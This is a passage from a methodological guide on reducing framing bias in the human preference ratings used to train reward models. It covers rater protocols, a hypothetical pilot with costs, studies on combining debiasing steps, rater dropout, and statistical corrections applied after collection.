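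The paper suggests that asking raters only which answer is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful answers. This is a conjecture, because the experiment compared how reward models scored one-word replies to questions about the best and the worst thing ever, and did not vary the question raters were asked. A developer who mainly wants to catch harmful answers can test this conjecture by asking half the raters "Which answer is worse?"

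The developer also controls the rater's role, but training raters can change that role unintentionally. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared research reports. Before starting, each had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. Practice like this makes the standard clearer but also teaches raters what their audience thinks.

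Framing in the item itself is harder to remove. The developer can rewrite a prompt or scenario in neutral terms, but should leave a model's answer unchanged and put the missing facts beside it.

If a framing gap remains, the next step depends on its cause.

| Probable cause | Sign in a trial | Step to try |
|---|---|---|
| Unread content | Raters miss errors near the end of long answers | Pay for reading time and remove deadlines, then try a short lock |
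| Unclear criteria | Raters' reasons appeal to different standards | A short rubric with concrete items |
| One-sided description | The gap shrinks when raters see the missing figure | A note that gives both figures |
| Known audience | Verdicts move towards a reviewer's known views | Rotating reviewers whose views raters don't know |

The table leaves out brief written reasons because they had little effect on the framing gap in the largest trial. They can still help the developer work out which cause applies.

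None of these steps will help if raters have no basis for a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving greetings and similar exchanges out of preference data, or asking raters only whether these exchanges are acceptable. They also recommend letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty.

### A worked pilot

Suppose a developer finds a 20-point framing gap in ratings of medical answers and tests three changes separately. One group of raters has a locked verdict button, a second scores twelve criteria that a formula turns into approval or rejection, and a third sees a note with both the survival and the death figures. A control group uses the original protocol. Each group supplies 800 ratings, 200 for each combination of answer quality (sound or flawed) and wording (survival or death). Raters earn $18 an hour. All the numbers in this example are invented and are not predictions of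 how these steps will perform.

| Protocol | Framing gap | Merit gap | Seconds per rating | Raters' pay per 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20 | 30 | 120 | $600 |
| Locked button | 24 | 36 | 150 | $750 |
| Twelve-item rubric | 10 | 15 | 240 | $1,200 |
| Note with both figures | 10 | 30 | 140 | $700 |

(Real costs vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference data, gives a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison and a time of 10 seconds to 5 minutes.)

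The rubric and the note both halve the framing gap, but the rubric doubles the cost of each rating and halves the merit gap too, so raters using it distinguish less between answers overall. Rubric scores can have this problem even when they are widely spread. In Yang and colleagues' study of legal answers, lawyers' rubric scores covered the full range but barely separated the better answers from the worse ones.

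The note is the best choice, but the evidence for it is weak. If the ratings are independent, the true reduction in the framing gap could be from about 1 to 19 points. The merit gap looks unchanged, but it could have risen or fallen by up to 9 points. The developer also tried three changes, which increases the chance that one of them looks good by luck. Allowing for this, the note may have no effect. The evidence against the rubric is stronger, because the merit gap fell by 15 points, with a plausible range of about 6 to 24.

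The developer should therefore drop the rubric and test the note again with new raters and new answers. About 700 ratings per combination, or 5,600 for the control and the note together, would reduce the uncertainty about the merit gap to 5 points either way. Paying the raters would cost about $3,600.

If an expert earning $60 an hour takes three minutes to write and check each note, and each answer gets one note and five ratings, the notes add $600 per thousand ratings. The developer should therefore use them only for answers that give one-sided figures. If a tenth of answers do, the average added cost is $60 per thousand ratings.

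The locked button increases both gaps by a fifth, as a reduction in noise would, but this pilot is too small to show that the increase is real. If it is, 1,000 ratings with the lock would distinguish sound answers from flawed ones about as reliably as 1,500 plain ratings, which would cost $900. Buying more plain ratings is therefore a reasonable but slightly more expensive alternative to the lock.

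Collecting more ratings without the note can't replace adding it. Suppose the better of two answers deserves 15 more points of approval for its quality, but it uses the death rate. Under the control protocol, that wording lowers its approval by 20 points, so it trails by 5. Ten times as many ratings would only make the developer more certain of the wrong order. With the note, the wording lowers its approval by 10 points, so the better answer leads by 5.

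### Combining steps

*Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) is the most useful test of combining steps. Each of 1,975 people in the United States read one wording of the disease problem. Some chose a program immediately. Others first wrote a short explanation, worked through a cost-benefit calculation, or did the calculation and then wrote the explanation.

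The framing gap was 26.8 points with neither step, 24.8 with the calculation alone, 30.5 with reasons alone and 12.9 with both. From the published figures, the true reduction from using both steps could be anywhere from about 2 to 26 points. The evidence that the steps strengthen each other is weaker, because that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The framing effect shrank at least as much among people whose calculations were inconsistent as among people whose calculations made sense. This is a reason for caution, because the arithmetic may have made people less sure of their choice rather than better informed, and we can't tell which from the disease problem.

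In a separate, somewhat reassuring experiment, 1,171 people read about an expansion of crop insurance that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. Without the steps, support was 5 points lower for the 2,500-job version. With both steps it was 10.8 points higher, so the combination seems to have made people more responsive to merit, though the margin of error is wide. With the reasons step alone, support was 5.9 points higher for that version, and the further gain from adding the calculation could easily be due to chance.

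In the remaining experiment, on a highway bill, combining the steps worked no better than the calculation alone. Support was 30.4 points higher when people read that their own party backed the bill than when they read that the other party did. The calculation cut this gap to 18.1 points, and with written reasons added, the gap was 19.8. A developer therefore can't assume that two useful steps will be better than one. Testing this takes four groups: one with neither step, two with one step each, and one with both. Chen and Libgober note that detecting even moderate effects of this kind takes thousands of participants.

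Shorter combinations have less support. *Debiasing in a Minute or Less, or Too Good to Be True?* (2019) reports that having people ask themselves "How certain am I?" and "Why?" was ineffective in all three experiments. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* describes a 1,748-person comparison of several steps, including a delay, written justification, training, and training with justification. The outcome was performance on a test of reflective thinking, so the results don't show whether any of these steps would reduce a framing gap.

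Raters who explain their ratings in writing to a reviewer whose views they know will probably shift towards those views, as people did in Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's experiment on political opinions. If framing has influenced the reviewer's views, it might then also affect the ratings, but the experiment did not vary framing and so did not test this.

The effect of a delay before a rubric is also a conjecture. Raters who wait to see the criteria have time to form an overall impression of the answer, which may then affect every score. It makes more sense to show the criteria first, then the answer, and to lock scoring until raters have had time to read the answer.

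*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how people judge paintings, used roughly this order. Annotators had to spend at least 10 seconds on the rubric before their first task, then at least 5 seconds on each painting or 10 on each pair. Their median times were 12–46 seconds per painting and 21–28 seconds per pair, so the minimums probably didn't delay most judgments. All annotators worked under these rules, so the study doesn't show whether the rules helped.

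Nobody seems to have tested whether showing both frames before asking for a justification works better than either step alone. The combination is reasonable because raters would see both figures before they start writing. Showing the second frame after the justification would be riskier, since raters would already have defended a verdict based on one frame. The order of the frames could still influence raters' first argument, so the developer should randomise it.

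### Slower tasks and the raters who stay

Some extra steps take less time than developers expect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two answers and 455 seconds, or 9% longer, when they also marked passages. Most of the work was reading a difficult question and two long answers. Marking passages would add a much larger percentage to a comparison that takes 20 seconds.

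Workers' experience can also affect how much time a step adds. In their pilot, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) paid twice as much for relevance judgments with a supporting excerpt as for those without. Experienced workers took no longer on judgments with an excerpt, so the main study paid the same for both. But the researchers warn that some workers may have expected the excerpt task to take longer and avoided it, abandoned it or rushed.

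Such departures can be common. Han, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing*, counted 1.64 abandoned tasks for every completed one in a large project on search results. Workers spent 616 unpaid hours on the abandoned tasks, about a quarter of all working time. Workers who left did poorer work than those who finished. Their judgments also got worse as they went on, and they spent less time writing justifications.

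The hourly wage most influenced whether people left, followed by the effort they expected and the quality checks. In a survey of workers on one platform, nearly a third mentioned subjective tasks and doubts about how their answers would be received. Reviewing raters' opinions could therefore lead them to leave unless the developer explains that disagreement won't reduce their pay.

A step can appear to work just because some raters leave. Suppose half of 100 raters are careful, with a framing gap of 10 points and a merit gap of 40, and the other half are hurried, with gaps of 30 and 20. Across all 100, the average framing gap is 20 points and the average merit gap is 30. If a slow rubric makes 30 of the hurried raters quit, the framing gap falls to 16 points and the merit gap rises to 34, although nobody judges differently. The ratings are better, but a short qualifying test might achieve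 the same for less. The remaining raters may also be less representative of the people who will use the model.

Losing people who don't read at all could instead widen both gaps. Morning Consult's *Using Effective Attention Checks in Surveys* points out that inattentive people are unlikely to react to the wording of the disease problem because they don't read it.

Chen and Libgober found a way to reduce differences in dropout between groups. In the first run of their disease experiment, only people assigned to the calculation had to do arithmetic, and dropout differed substantially between groups. In the second run, everyone did the calculation, either before or after choosing, and dropout was nearly equal. A developer can similarly have the control group complete the rubric after giving its verdict. It also helps to analyse the verdicts of everyone who started, including those who later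 left.

Slower tasks may tire raters too. A person completes 30 ratings an hour at 120 seconds each but only 15 at 240 seconds, so the developer should compare raters by time worked as well as by items completed. Attention may not decline steadily, since YouGov's *Attention check placement and formatting* reports that people passed attention checks more often when the checks came later in a survey. This is another reason to spread framed pairs and planted errors randomly through the session.

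### Correcting the ratings after collection

Developers who already have ratings may prefer to correct them instead of collecting new ones. For example, they can drop raters who contradict themselves, or give those raters' verdicts less weight when training the reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues describe both options but don't establish whether either produces a better reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it before hiring.

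Checking for inconsistency is fairly cheap if the developer plans for it. In one example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The source of that example puts the combined cost of repeats and framed pairs at 15–25% of the budget, although its own worked example comes to 7–10%.

Dropping inconsistent raters can strengthen a framing effect, because raters who are swayed by wording may give the same verdict every time they see the same pair. Suppose 100 raters compare two equally good answers, one that gives a survival rate and one that gives a death rate. Twenty always choose the survival wording, and the other 80 see no difference and pick at random, so about 60% choose the survival wording. When they judge the pair again, the 20 repeat their choice, but about 40 of the others change theirs. If the developer drops those 40, the share of raters who choose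 the survival wording rises to about 67%.

A proposal from May 2026 uses a language model to weight individual comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from a version of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the difference between the two rewards by β, the rater's assumed rationality, meaning how reliably a higher reward leads to a preference. (It is separate from the β that earlier measured how strongly training favours reward.) Developers usually give every comparison the same value. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate the probability *D* that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

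β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ determines where the weight starts to fall, and *k* determines how sharply. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30, so a choice with *D* = 0.3 gets a β of about 0.95 and one with *D* = 0.5 gets about 0.05. A comparison with a β that low has almost no effect on training, so the method works much like a filter. The estimate depends on the choice as well as the question, so an unbiased answer to a misleading question keeps its weight.

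The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They paired a correct answer with a biased one and created the labels themselves, rather than collecting human preferences, so that the biased answer won three times out of four. After training on these labels, the language model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time with the adjusted β, compared with 1.8% with a fixed β of 1. It had scored 42.4% before this training. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

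The improvement over a fixed β shows that the method can make training work even when most labels are wrong, provided that something can identify the wrong ones. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judging model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each kind of bias to correct the judging model when its judgments were consistently reversed.

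This method is harder to apply to framing, and Horter and colleagues discuss no separate result for it. Their questions had correct answers, but a rater who approves of a treatment after reading "85% survive" may have been influenced by the wording or may have good reasons, and the choice looks the same either way. The frame may also affect the judging model. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in using a language model to decide which human preferences to discount.

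A simpler correction is possible if the developer randomised the wording and recorded it. When one answer uses the survival rate and the other uses the death rate, the developer can model the probability of choosing the survival version as

1 / (1 + e^−(q − q′ + d)),

where *q* and *q′* are the rewards for content and *d* is the average advantage of the survival wording. The developer can estimate *d* along with the rewards and then leave it out when scoring answers. This removes only the average effect, so answers on which the wording has an unusually strong influence will still get the wrong reward.

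If every rater saw each answer in the same frame, the ratings measure only the sum *q* + *d*. For example, if 70% of raters approve of an answer in the survival wording, the developer can't tell whether the wording added 20 points or none. Dropping or reweighting raters doesn't help, because they all judged the answer in that wording. Agreement among raters doesn't help either, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out about biases that raters share because of their working conditions. To separate *q* from *d*, the developer has to show at least a sample of the answers to new raters in the other frame.
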